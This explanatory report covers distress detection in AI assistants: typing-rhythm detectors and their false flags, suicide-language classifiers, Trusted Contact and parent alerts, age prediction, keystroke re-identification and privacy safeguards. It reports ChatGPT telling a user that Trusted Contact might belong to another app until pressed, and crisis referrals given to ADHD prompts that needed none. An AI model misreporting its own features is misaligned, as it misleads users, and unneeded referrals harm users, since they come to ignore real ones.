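A detector that compares users with one another would wrongly flag many of the same people every week, because someone who types slowly in March will probably type slowly in April. If wrong flags instead fell at random each week, a user who was never distressed would have a 99.6% chance of at least one flag in a year of weekly checks with a specificity of 90%.

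People with motor impairments are the clearest example of users who would be wrongly flagged, because there is stronger evidence that typing reveals Parkinson's disease or pain than that it reveals depression. People who can only use one hand to type would also look unusually slow.

Older people tend to type more slowly. Someone writing in a second language may stop to look for a word, and someone with dyslexia may correct spelling more often. A detector could mistake any of these for slowed thinking or poor concentration.

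A detector that relies on typing speed and wrongly flags 10% of users overall would wrongly flag 22% of a group that types half a standard deviation more slowly than average. The detector with an AUC of 0.64 would find the same share of distressed people, so someone in this group who is not distressed would be as likely to be flagged as a distressed person elsewhere. In a group that types a full standard deviation more slowly, the detector would wrongly flag 39%. If that group had 50 million users, this would mean about 19 million wrong flags each week, instead of 5 million at the 10% rate.

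Average accuracy figures hide these differences. Spittal and colleagues, for example, pooled their results by outcome and study design, so their results can't show whether a model makes more mistakes about disabled or older people. A company could measure this quite cheaply for its own detector. About 400 people from each group who were not distressed would be enough to estimate a false-flag rate of 10% to within three percentage points. The company would have to recruit volunteers willing to share their disability, age or first language.

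Comparing each user with their own past would remove many of these errors, but it would work less well when the cause varies. Arthritis can flare up, and a tremor can change with the timing of medication. Someone who writes to the assistant in Polish one week and in English the next may seem to have slowed down suddenly.

A personal baseline would reduce wrong flags for someone whose typing varies a lot because of an illness, but it would also make the detector more likely to miss real distress in that person.

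## What assistants detect today and what they do with a flag

The distress detectors that OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described analyze what people write. Text can reveal far more than typing rhythm, as when someone writes that they want to die, but software often misreads even explicit words.

### Finding suicidal language

Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, collected what young people typed in all their phone apps. The two main groups contained 465 adolescents at elevated risk of suicide, who typed more than six million entries, such as messages and web searches. The researchers compiled a list of suicide-related words and phrases adapted to teenage slang, such as "kms" for "kill myself". They compared this list with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024, given a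 few examples but no special training.

Trained staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 participants to test both methods. Only 749 of the entries (0.44%) concerned suicide. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | Word list | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide-related entries found (sensitivity) | 86% | 86% |
| Flags that were right (positive predictive value) | 57% | 36% |
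| Wrong flags | about 490 | about 1,150 |
| Other entries left unflagged (specificity) | 99.7% | 99.3% |

A specificity above 99% is much better than a typing detector could be expected to achieve, but it applies to single entries, and people type thousands of them. In one group, the word list flagged 8,247 entries from 140 adolescents, an average of 59 each. Staff found that 47% of the flagged entries had nothing to do with suicide. If a company sent an alert after any flagged entry, it would probably eventually send one about nearly everybody.

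The list did worse in a third group, with its F1 score falling from 0.68 to 0.40. This group was 30 younger participants at lower risk, and only 0.06% of their entries concerned suicide. General users of an assistant probably resemble this group more than they resemble the adolescents at high risk.

Many of the entries that did concern suicide weren't warnings. About 20% of the suicide-related entries were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms", and others were about friends, celebrities or the past. Only 14.5% expressed active thoughts of suicide or suicidal behaviour that were the writer's own, current and apparently serious. About half of all flagged entries weren't about suicide, so roughly 8% of the list's flags were for such a message.

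Telling serious messages from jokes is worthwhile because adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour had about three times the odds of writing a serious message, but joked about suicide no more often than the others. GPT-4o mini did this poorly. When the researchers asked it to pick out the serious, current, first-person messages from the flagged entries, it found 65% of them, and 34% of its choices were right. Newer or specially trained models may well do better, but some of the difficulty would remain, because the clinicians who read the messages also found it hard to judge intent without more context.

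Bloom and colleagues also point out that none of these methods can detect suicidal thoughts that a young person never types. Researchers don't know which kinds of suicidal language, if any, predict danger in the next few days.

### Finding depression in ordinary writing

Someone who never mentions suicide might still write differently when depressed. In *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues reviewed 123 publications and pooled results from 50 independent datasets. The average AUC was 0.79, well above the 0.64 for the strongest link between typing and symptoms in AURORA. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 71%.

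These results mostly come from people answering questions about themselves. More than half of the studies used one family of recorded interviews, in which a virtual interviewer talked to participants about their lives. The review also used the best model from each dataset, which tends to inflate the pooled figures.

One study in the review is much closer to the case of a user asking only for practical help. It tested whether depression could be detected in emails that 4,070 cancer patients had sent to their care teams, using diagnoses in the patients' medical records as labels. The AUC was 0.54, and the model identified 13% of the depressed patients. Text seems to reveal depression fairly well when people are describing how they are, but hardly at all when they are arranging treatment.

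### What a transcript leaves out

Morrin and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. Two users may write much the same thing while one is agitated and certain and the other is calm and open to doubt. A patient whose writing is disorganised may pose no risk. They therefore propose measuring the person as well as the text. After a short chat, researchers could ask users how certain they are of a belief, whether they would still consider evidence against it, how strong their urge to continue is and, the next day, how they slept.

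Their second argument is that risk often builds gradually. Clinicians report that a minority of users drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Some users may lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from other people without either side writing anything that looks unsafe. A detector that checks messages one at a time would miss this. Most safety tests would miss it too, because they use conversations of one or a few turns, while harmful conversations often run to hundreds. The evidence is mainly published cases and clinical reports, so it doesn't establish how common such harm is.

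In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, but the researchers confirmed only 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. A detector that looked only for suicidal language would therefore have had very few messages to flag.

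Conversations tended to go on much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship between user and chatbot, so length might be a warning sign. However, the researchers had no comparison group and selected logs that showed evidence of delusions, so the study can't show how many people have equally long conversations about a novel or a piece of software without coming to harm.

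OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help ChatGPT identify "subtle or evolving cues" as risk emerges over time. These updates should help ChatGPT notice distress that users hint at, but it would need a different kind of signal for users who give no hints.

### Whether usage patterns add anything

The obvious possible signs of distress are how much people use an assistant and when. Morrin and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that heavier chatbot use may be linked to worse mental health. The link could exist because heavy use harms people, because unhappy people seek out chatbots, or both. A detector could work whichever explanation is true, but only if the link is strong, and heavy use also has many causes unrelated to distress.

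Some evidence supports using time of day as a signal. In both of the main groups that Bloom and colleagues studied, entries were most likely to contain suicide-related language between midnight and 6 a.m. But this language was rare at every hour. The list flagged 0.39% of entries in one group and 0.31% in the other, so even if the rate tripled at night, about 99% of night-time entries would not be flagged.

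Usage patterns might be more useful for checking a text flag than for finding users who don't mention their distress. Suppose some pattern of late-night use is twice as common among people with suicidal thoughts as among everyone else, whatever they write. If a text flag has an 8% chance of pointing to a serious message, the usage pattern would raise that to about 15%, giving the company somewhat more reason to act on the message. For a user who has written nothing of concern, the pattern would raise the chance from the 0.15% base rate to 0.3%, which is still almost no reason to suspect a problem.

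Many people also use assistants too little to have a usual pattern. In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues analysed what 3,363 young Americans typed into chatbot apps over nine months of 2025, using data from the keyboard of a monitoring app their parents had installed. The median user typed into a chatbot on only four days, and the median day's use of an app was six messages. The keyboard was optional and could miss some use, so the real figures may be higher, but most of these young people provided far less than eight weeks of data for a personal baseline.

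In the same data, young people typed most on days when their chats involved violence, followed by sexual role-play, romantic role-play and emotional support. A program that saw only the word count couldn't distinguish a child who wanted comfort from one who was acting out a battle. Maheux and colleagues analysed what people typed but did not measure their well-being, and they call for studies that do both.

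A proper test would record typing and usage in a general assistant, measure distress separately and check whether the typing and usage data improve on text alone for new users. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, used data close to this design. In one of their two datasets, 110 people talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks, and the researchers had their depression, anxiety and loneliness scores. They studied the chatbot's replies and did not analyse how people typed. A similar study that recorded key timings could test a distress detector directly, though 110 people would probably be too few.

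### Trusted Contact and alerts to parents

OpenAI's most direct response to a flag on an adult is to tell someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature in May, and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a help page, gives the current rules. It works as follows:

1. The user opens the settings and names one adult, such as a friend or relative. The feature is optional and does nothing until the user does this.
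2. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If they decline, the user can choose somebody else.
3. Automated systems look for signs that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern. If they find any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
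4. Trained staff review the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the staff agree that there may be a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It says that the user discussed suicide in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in. It does not include any of the chat.

The warning in the third step is an important protection because, according to the help page, a conversation won't go to human review under this process unless the user has received the warning. Users can also remove their contact at any time. These safeguards leave open whether agreeing to the process in advance is adequate consent.

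The process would not work for a detector based on typing. Staff can read a conversation about suicide and judge whether the software flagged it by mistake. If the software flagged slow typing in a conversation about spreadsheets, nothing in the text could confirm or refute the flag. The message to the contact would also have to give a much vaguer reason for concern.

Few people may know that Trusted Contact exists. In September, an NPR reporter found that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to them, their editor or several other users. A producer new to ChatGPT then created an account and saw no mention of the feature during sign-up. When she asked about it in a voice chat, ChatGPT told her she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted. OpenAI told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice chats and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to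 people who type about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Experts who spoke to NPR saw some value in the idea. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside runs support groups for people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. Participants in her focus groups wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. But another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, which could stop them from naming anyone.

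Parents with a linked account can receive similar alerts about their teenagers. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that focuses on children and technology, tested these alerts for its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent and held conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations were explicit from the start, but no parent account received an alert. OpenAI told the organisation that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, which may explain some of the failures, but some accounts had been linked for longer.

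Alerts did arrive in other tests that lasted weeks. One account produced two alerts from 990 prompts, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource. One alert arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other after three days. A later account produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topic. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend more on the account's history than on how serious a message is. That may be right, but accounts with hundreds of crisis prompts also have many more chances to trigger an alert, and four alerts are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

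A smaller test by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate also found that alerts were unreliable. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that researchers set up one account for a 13-year-old in each of four countries and asked about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs. The linked parent accounts received two alerts in Ireland, one in Britain, and none in the United States or Canada. All three alerts were about suicide and self-harm. With only one account per country, the differences between countries could be due to chance.

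These tests used invented conversations, so they can't measure the detector's sensitivity for real teenagers. They show that the system can miss explicit statements, which should be much easier to detect than unspoken distress.

### Anthropic and companion apps

Anthropic also relies on text. Its *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for potential suicidal thoughts and for fictional scenarios about suicide or self-harm. When it flags a conversation, a banner offers the user ways to talk to a trained professional or call a helpline. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* also describes a free safety plan and a directory of services in other countries.

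Anthropic has separate procedures for safety concerns that reach it in other ways, such as reports from users or third parties. These could help a few people who reveal nothing in their chats, because a friend may notice their distress and report it.

Assistants tend to be weakest at detecting problems other than suicide. Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They found that the assistants had become better at handling explicit content about suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people.

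Companion apps, which people use for friendship or role-play, may respond quite differently to the same distress. Chu and colleagues compared conversations with Replika, Character.AI and the GPT-4.1 chatbot. They sorted users' messages by the kind of vulnerability shown and the replies by type, then estimated which types of reply each chatbot tended to give. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice and Replika to ask questions and express care, while Character.AI had no dominant type of reply.

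Replika and Character.AI users chose to donate their conversations, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study, so some of the differences may reflect the users or the setting. GPT-4.1's change over time is easier to interpret because it was measured within one study. Over four weeks, it asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions, which would have given them less chance to explain what was wrong.

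### Age prediction as a precedent

OpenAI already infers one kind of vulnerability from behaviour when it estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. Its system uses the topics discussed, the times of use and how long the account has existed. OpenAI says in its announcement that it defaults to the safer experience when it isn't confident about someone's age. A flagged account loses access to some content, such as graphic violence and sexual role-play, but the user can keep chatting.

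The age-detection system misclassifies both minors and adults. The Decoder, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that the system classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million people among roughly 100 million underage weekly users. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults, including paying subscribers, had ended up in teen mode. It suggests that late-night use may contribute to this error. A distress detector might well treat late-night use as a warning sign too.

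About a tenth of users are under 18, so this case is roughly comparable to the earlier example of milder distress. If the system correctly flags 88 million minors and wrongly flags an assumed 5% of 900 million adults, about a third of its flags will be wrong. Even a system far more accurate than any typing detector could therefore inconvenience 45 million people.

Common Sense Media also tried to trigger the system with accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and said that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes mentioned that age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved into teen mode. The age predictor is apparently separate from the model that writes the replies, so it can miss an age that appears in them. A distress detector could similarly miss signs of distress that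 the assistant mentions in its replies.

OpenAI gives users a way to correct mistakes in its age prediction. According to its help page, people can see their age category in the settings, and anyone the system moves into teen mode receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Depending on the country, they can send a selfie or an identity document to a company called Persona, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI does not receive the image and stops predicting a person's age once they have verified it. An adult who doesn't want their behaviour analysed can therefore avoid this only by giving a third party a photograph of their face or identity document.

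A similar appeal would not work for distress. A user could tell the company they are fine, but the detector would be meant to find people who say that when they aren't. The company would miss many of those users if it accepted every denial, but otherwise people who really were fine would have no way to clear themselves. Distress is also less predictable than age. Someone who is well today may be distressed next month, so no single check could settle the matter.

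### From a gentler reply to a call for help

The least intrusive response to a flag is to change how the assistant replies, for example by making it more patient or having it ask how the user is. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that, after changes to its model, 65% to 80% fewer replies in sensitive conversations fell short of its standards. This measures the quality of the replies, not whether users felt better or were safer.

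A question may be the most useful of these changes for someone who hasn't disclosed anything, because it gives them the chance to. It also does little harm if the flag is wrong, though users would soon get irritated if they were asked about their feelings every time they worked late. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT became much less likely to ask teenagers questions after ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026. The share of its replies to crisis prompts that contained at least one question fell from virtually all to 13%.

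Offering a helpline is slightly more intrusive, because it shows users that the software has flagged something that may be wrong. According to Anthropic's help page, which uses answers prepared with the crisis-support company ThroughLine, studies consistently find that crisis counselling reduces distress. This supports putting people in touch with a counsellor, but it doesn't show how many people contact one after seeing a banner.

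Common Sense Media ran the same prompts before and after the August launch and counted how often ChatGPT named a crisis line. The table covers only prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource.

| Subject of the prompt | Named a crisis line before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
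| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so teen mode may not have caused the decline. ChatGPT also suggested talking to a trusted adult more often, in 94% of replies after the launch, up from 87%. For a depressed teenager who isn't in immediate danger, that may be better advice than contacting a helpline.

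In the same tests, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one. Common Sense Media warns that teenagers who keep seeing unnecessary referrals may stop reading them before they need one.

Refusing to continue is still more intrusive, and could do harm even when the flag is right. Morrin and colleagues point out that patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends prematurely, and that an unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule is harmful, since a chatbot is not a therapist. But it is a good reason to test how an assistant should end a conversation before treating refusal as the safe option.

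Human review can prevent some mistaken alerts, but it means that a stranger reads a private conversation, and it takes staff and time. Even an hour may be too long in an acute crisis, and the help page for Trusted Contact tells users not to rely on the feature in an emergency.

Contacting somebody else is even more intrusive, because the user can't undo it. A friend may arrive in time to help, but a wrong alert could frighten the friend and embarrass the user. Alerting the wrong person could also be dangerous. In one of Common Sense Media's test conversations, a fictional 14-year-old wrote that her abusive father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him, and an alert to such a parent could endanger a real child. Trusted Contact reduces this risk by letting adults choose who is alerted, but a teenager who links an account to a parent has much less choice.

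A fast response can save lives, but it can also make such mistakes worse. In Common Sense Media's evaluations of mental health apps designed for teenagers, explicit disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. That speed is reasonable when a teenager has described a plan to die, but if the flag were based only on how the teenager typed, the caller would have nothing definite to tell the parent.

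Any of these responses may also change what people are willing to write. Bloom and colleagues warn that young people who know software is monitoring them may use coded language, move to another platform or stop disclosing suicidal thoughts. A system that alerts others too readily could therefore lead more users to hide their distress, when those are the users it was meant to find. This risk would be most serious if the response were to call the police.

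### Safeguards for every user

A company can avoid many of these problems by protecting all users in the same way, without trying to work out who is distressed. ChatGPT, for example, is trained not to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, whether the person asking is in crisis, writing a thriller or curious. This can protect a user who has hidden their distress until that moment.

Some protections apply to a whole age group. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes default limits on content about self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities, along with reminders to take a break. Parents with linked accounts can also set hours when the app is unavailable. Moore and colleagues note that Character.AI announced it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. These measures depend on knowing a user's age, but they don't require judging the user's mental state.

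Limits on conversation length could address the gradual risk that worries Morrin and colleagues. In 2023, Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chatbot sessions after finding that longer conversations were more likely to stray from the intended tone. A cap is crude because it also interrupts someone halfway through debugging a program. It may be more acceptable to let users continue after a reminder, or to start a new conversation that keeps only what they need for the task.

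Companies could also offer everyone a way to get help before they need it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer Trusted Contact to all users before any emergency. OpenAI could do this on the sign-up screen. Some people would skip it, and those who feel unable to confide in anybody might be the most likely to, but the offer wouldn't single them out or tell them that software had flagged them as unwell.

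Universal safeguards can't replace every response to a flag. A company can't ask a billion people's friends to check on them every week, and many adults would object to restrictions designed for teenagers. If someone has written that they intend to die tonight, treating them like every other user would be negligent.

In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, Common Sense Media's testers saw only two break reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread across several chats. OpenAI could fix this by counting a teenager's total time in the app, which it could do without analysing their typing or estimating their mood.

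## What else the same data reveals

A company that times its users' typing to detect distress collects the same data from users who aren't distressed. The timings can help identify who is typing, and they contain clues to age, gender and disease. Someone could use them for these purposes even if the distress detector didn't work.

### Recognising people by their typing

Some security companies use typing rhythm to check that the person logging in is the account holder. Their software compares the new typing with stored samples and accepts it if the two are similar enough. A stricter threshold lets in fewer strangers but turns away more genuine users. Researchers usually report the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally common.

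In *TypeNet*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020) showed that this could work for very large numbers of people. They used data from 168,000 volunteers who each memorised and typed 15 English sentences on a web page, where ordinary browser code recorded every key press and release to the millisecond. They trained a neural network to turn a stretch of typing into 128 numbers, which were more alike for two samples from the same person than for samples from different people. The network could compare people who weren't in its training data. With five stored samples of 50 keystrokes each, the equal error rate was 4.8% for 1,000 people and about 5% for 100,000.

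Error rates have fallen since then. On *KVC-onGoing* (2024), a benchmark with typing from about 185,000 people, the best system had an equal error rate of 3.33% on desktop keyboards and 3.61% on phones. *Type2Branch* (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024) describes that system and reports rates of 0.77% and 1.03% when each person has their own threshold. Those lower rates are optimistic because the benchmark sets each person's threshold using the same 30 comparisons it uses to count errors.

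Confirming that a typist is a particular person is much easier than finding an unknown typist in a crowd. Suppose a manager wants to know which of 50 employees produced an unsigned typing sample. At a threshold that wrongly matches 1% of strangers, the best desktop system would match the right employee 88% of the time and would wrongly match at least one other employee in about 39% of searches. A stricter threshold that wrongly matches one stranger in 1,000 would still produce a million wrong matches among a billion accounts and would miss the right person 44% of the time.

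In the benchmark, the best desktop system also ranked the right person first in 98% of searches, but each search included only about 20 other people. With 1,000 candidates, a later version of TypeNet ranked the right person first 67% of the time on desktop keyboards and 26% on phones. When the researchers removed candidates from other countries, the desktop figure rose to 84%.

Most of these volunteers typed set sentences over a short period, which makes recognition easier. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) reports an equal error rate of 10.05% when people typed whatever they liked. Typing also changes over time. In *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026), 85 people typed 40 short passwords every week for eight weeks. Across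 four recognition methods, equal error rates rose from 15% to 27% within the same week to 26% to 37% after seven weeks. Drift of this size would also affect the personal baselines that a distress detector needs.

Removing names and account numbers from a log of key timings doesn't make it anonymous. Suppose a woman uses an assistant at work and opens a second account under a false name to ask about leaving her husband. Her language, time zone and internet connection might narrow the search for the second account to a few dozen, and her typing could then be used to identify the right one. Typing alone would not be enough to link the two accounts among a billion others.

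The company could reduce this risk by keeping only summaries, such as a weekly median delay. Millions of people type at about the same speed, so that figure alone would identify almost nobody, though a long list of such measures would be more distinctive.

Recognising people by how they type could help a distress detector tell apart two people who share an account. The company would then be identifying household members who may never have signed up.

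### Age, gender and disease

In *Sharing Secrets with Agents*, Buckley, Nurse and colleagues tried to infer the characteristics of anonymous chatbot users from how they typed and moved the mouse. The researchers had 239 people use a web application to click on targets, copy a passage from *Dracula* and describe the plot of the last film they had watched. Results from these tasks may not hold for real chats.

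| Characteristic | Best accuracy, keyboard only | Best accuracy, keyboard and mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 60% | 68% |
| Handedness | 74% | 81% |
| Age | 24% | 28% |
| Hours spent on electronic devices | 19% | 22% |

Each figure in the last column is the best of 18 combinations of method and feature set, which makes the results look better than they are. The 81% accuracy for handedness is hard to judge because the researchers discarded some of the data to even out the groups. In an ordinary sample, 81% would be worse than always guessing "right-handed", since about nine people in ten are. Buckley and colleagues call the accuracy generally low and doubt that it is good enough to tailor a chatbot to its user.

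The researchers wanted to adapt the chatbot to each user because they hoped people would then disclose more sensitive information, and that aim matters as much as the accuracy. An assistant could use the same approach on someone who had decided not to talk about their distress.

The evidence on inferring age from touchscreen typing is mostly indirect. One of the eight systems tested on *KVC-onGoing* scored pairs of strangers clearly differently depending on whether they were in the same age group, although it was trained only to recognise individuals. On phones, the benchmark's measure of this skew was 43% for that system and 3% to 7% for the other seven.

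The benchmark's organisers call typing a "privacy-friendly" biometric because error rates differed little between demographic groups and raw timings don't show a person's age as immediately as a face does. But the one exceptional system suggests that the timings do contain information about age and that most models made little use of it.

*Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function* (Viviani, Liso and Craighero, 2025) suggests why age might affect typing on a phone. Older people learned to handle physical objects long before they used a touchscreen, while younger people learned both together, so the two groups may control their fingers differently. The review presents this as a question for future research.

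The evidence is much stronger for Parkinson's disease. Alfalahi and colleagues found that typing could detect it with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 83%. Many of the models rely on dwell time, since the disease makes finger movements slow and stiff. Doctors usually recognise the main symptoms only after a patient has lost at least half of the affected nerve cells, so an earlier warning could be valuable. However, the models were more accurate for older patients and those who had been ill for longer. Four of the studies also appear to have used the same 42 patients and 43 healthy people.

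If 1% of an assistant's older users had Parkinson's disease, only about 5% of the flags from such a model would be right. A user who asked for help with a spreadsheet could end up with a record suggesting a brain disease they probably don't have. A company that wanted only to detect distress might never run this analysis, but anyone who obtained its raw timings could run it years later.

Timing data can also help show whether someone composed a text or copied it. People composing tend to pause before difficult words and phrases, while people copying type more evenly. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) used seven timing measures to separate genuine composition from copied or faked typing, with an AUC of 0.83 on data from 4,971 writers. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, proposes the method for universities,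 publishers and courts. A university could therefore want an assistant's timing data for a purpose unrelated to students' welfare.

### Habits visible in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the content of a phone's internet traffic, but usually not its timing or which services the phone contacts. *Digital Phenotyping via Passive Network Traffic Monitoring* (2026) tested how much of a person's routine remains visible. At New York University, 29 students sent their phones' internet traffic through the researchers' server for about two weeks. The server recorded times, the names of the services contacted and the amount of data, but not the content.

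The researchers could attribute only 1.5% of the uploaded data to a particular app, but they could identify at least one app in 98.7% of the ten-minute periods. One student was active at regular hours during the day and much less at night, and often used games and business apps. Another used social media at irregular hours, including late at night, and used food delivery apps more. The researchers did not measure mood or health, so the second student may have been struggling or may simply have preferred to eat late.

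Internet providers and mobile carriers routinely see similar data, so a provider might know that a student's phone had contacted an assistant at four every morning, even if the assistant's company had deleted its logs. The company would see only the student's use of its own service, but it would also have the text of the conversations.

Seven students said they had sometimes turned off the monitoring for activities they considered private, such as banking, even though the researchers couldn't see any content. This hid the activity but left a gap in the record, which can itself suggest that someone was doing something private. Many of the gaps had ordinary causes, such as a dead battery.

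### Why a distress flag is sensitive

A list of key timings means little to most people who might obtain it, but anyone can understand a field marked "probably distressed". The flag is a health inference, even if the detector used only typing speed. It may also record something the user chose not to share. In a survey of 491 people in the UK, Buckley and colleagues found that respondents were less comfortable disclosing mental health issues to a chatbot than to a human.

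If the company stores the distress flag, others may obtain it. Hackers could publish it. A lawyer in a custody dispute could ask a court to order its release, and a parent flagged this way would struggle to challenge a score based on pauses in typing. If the user has a work account, a manager might see the flag and pass them over for promotion. Advertisers might pay to reach people when they seem distressed, for instance to sell them loans or gambling.

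Wrong flags could do the same damage. In the earlier example of a detector for suicidal planning, a leak of one week's flags would expose about 100 million people wrongly labeled as suicidal.

Such inferences have already attracted commercial interest. In May 2017, The Australian reported that a leaked Facebook document described how the company could tell from posts, photos and other activity when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or worthless. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It said the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, relied on anonymous and aggregated data, and had never been used to target advertisements. It also admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review.

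If Facebook's reply is accurate, it rules out the worst use of the data, but aggregated data can still be commercially useful. An advertiser who learned that teenagers tended to feel worst on a particular evening could buy advertisements for that evening without knowing how any one teenager felt.

The second case involved people who had disclosed their distress. Crisis Text Line, a US non-profit that supports people in crisis by text message, shared conversation data with Loris, a for-profit company it had helped to create, which used the data to develop customer service software. After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, Crisis Text Line defended it, saying it had removed identifying details and that its terms of service disclosed the sharing. Within days, it ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data.

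Neither case involved typing rhythm, and neither organisation is known to have sold a list of distressed people. But both show that an organisation can use information about distress commercially without naming anyone, so a promise to anonymise the data doesn't rule out such uses.

### Protecting the raw data

A company can avoid collecting key timings by running the detector on the user's phone. The phone would calculate the typing measures, compare them with the user's baseline and delete the timings. The company's servers would then hold none of this data for a hacker to steal. The phone would still store the baseline and any distress flag, which could endanger someone whose partner can unlock the phone.

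A phone can calculate simple measures, such as a median delay, with no loss of accuracy, but the company would then find it harder to check how often the detector was wrong.

The distress flag can stay on the phone only if the app's response to it also happens there. The app could show a helpline number without contacting the server. But to make the assistant's replies gentler, the app would have to send an instruction to the language model on the server, and the company could infer the flag from that instruction.

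Another option is to make the timestamps coarser. Condrey proposes rounding each delay down to a multiple of 5 ms, which changes a delay of about 100 ms by up to 5% but a pause longer than a second by less than 0.5%. This should blur the fine rhythm that identifies people while preserving the long pauses that reflect thought.

A 5 ms clock probably gives little protection against being recognised. Condrey cites an earlier experiment in which coarsening the clock from under a millisecond to 15 ms raised the error rate for recognising people by 4.2%. Even if that means percentage points, a system that started with a 3.3% error rate would still be right more than 90% of the time. Condrey's own estimates of the trade-off between privacy and accuracy are projected from other studies, not measured.

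Rounding to whole seconds would hide much more, including dwell times and the rhythm between individual keys, but a detector could still estimate typing speed. If someone takes 12 seconds to type 60 characters, rounding the start and end times changes the measured duration by less than a second, or about 8% at most, and these errors largely cancel out over many messages. Pauses of several seconds and use at four in the morning would also remain visible.

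The company can also delete timings quickly. If it deletes them after a week, a hacker or a court can obtain only the last week's timings, along with any summaries and flags the company has kept. A personal baseline needs a longer history, but the company could keep eight weekly medians and delete the timings used to calculate them. This would reduce accuracy only slightly, though engineers could not apply a better measure to the deleted data later.

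Leaked typing data may become less useful for identifying people as their typing changes. But Parkinson and colleagues found that error rates after seven weeks were still well below the 50% expected from guessing, even with short passwords.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server run calculations on data without decrypting it. The phone would encrypt the typing measures, the server would run the detector on them, and the phone would decrypt the result. The company would see neither the measures nor the result, but it would still know when the person used the service. A simple model can work this way with little loss of accuracy. A complex model may need approximations that reduce accuracy, and could take far more computing power than it would on unencrypted data.

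Encrypted computation has the same limitation as processing on the phone. If only the user can decrypt the distress flag, the company cannot send a counsellor or alert a friend unless the user's phone passes the flag on. If the company can decrypt it, a court can order the company to do so.

### Why aggregation cannot help one person

Aggregation means releasing only totals, such as how many users in a country were flagged last week. Totals can still expose individuals. For example, a report might show five flagged employees in a team of 50, then four after one person leaves. Anyone who knows that nobody else's flag has changed can work out that the person who left was flagged.

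*Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise. It guarantees that changing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and the company chooses ε (epsilon). A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a simple count, the company can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε.

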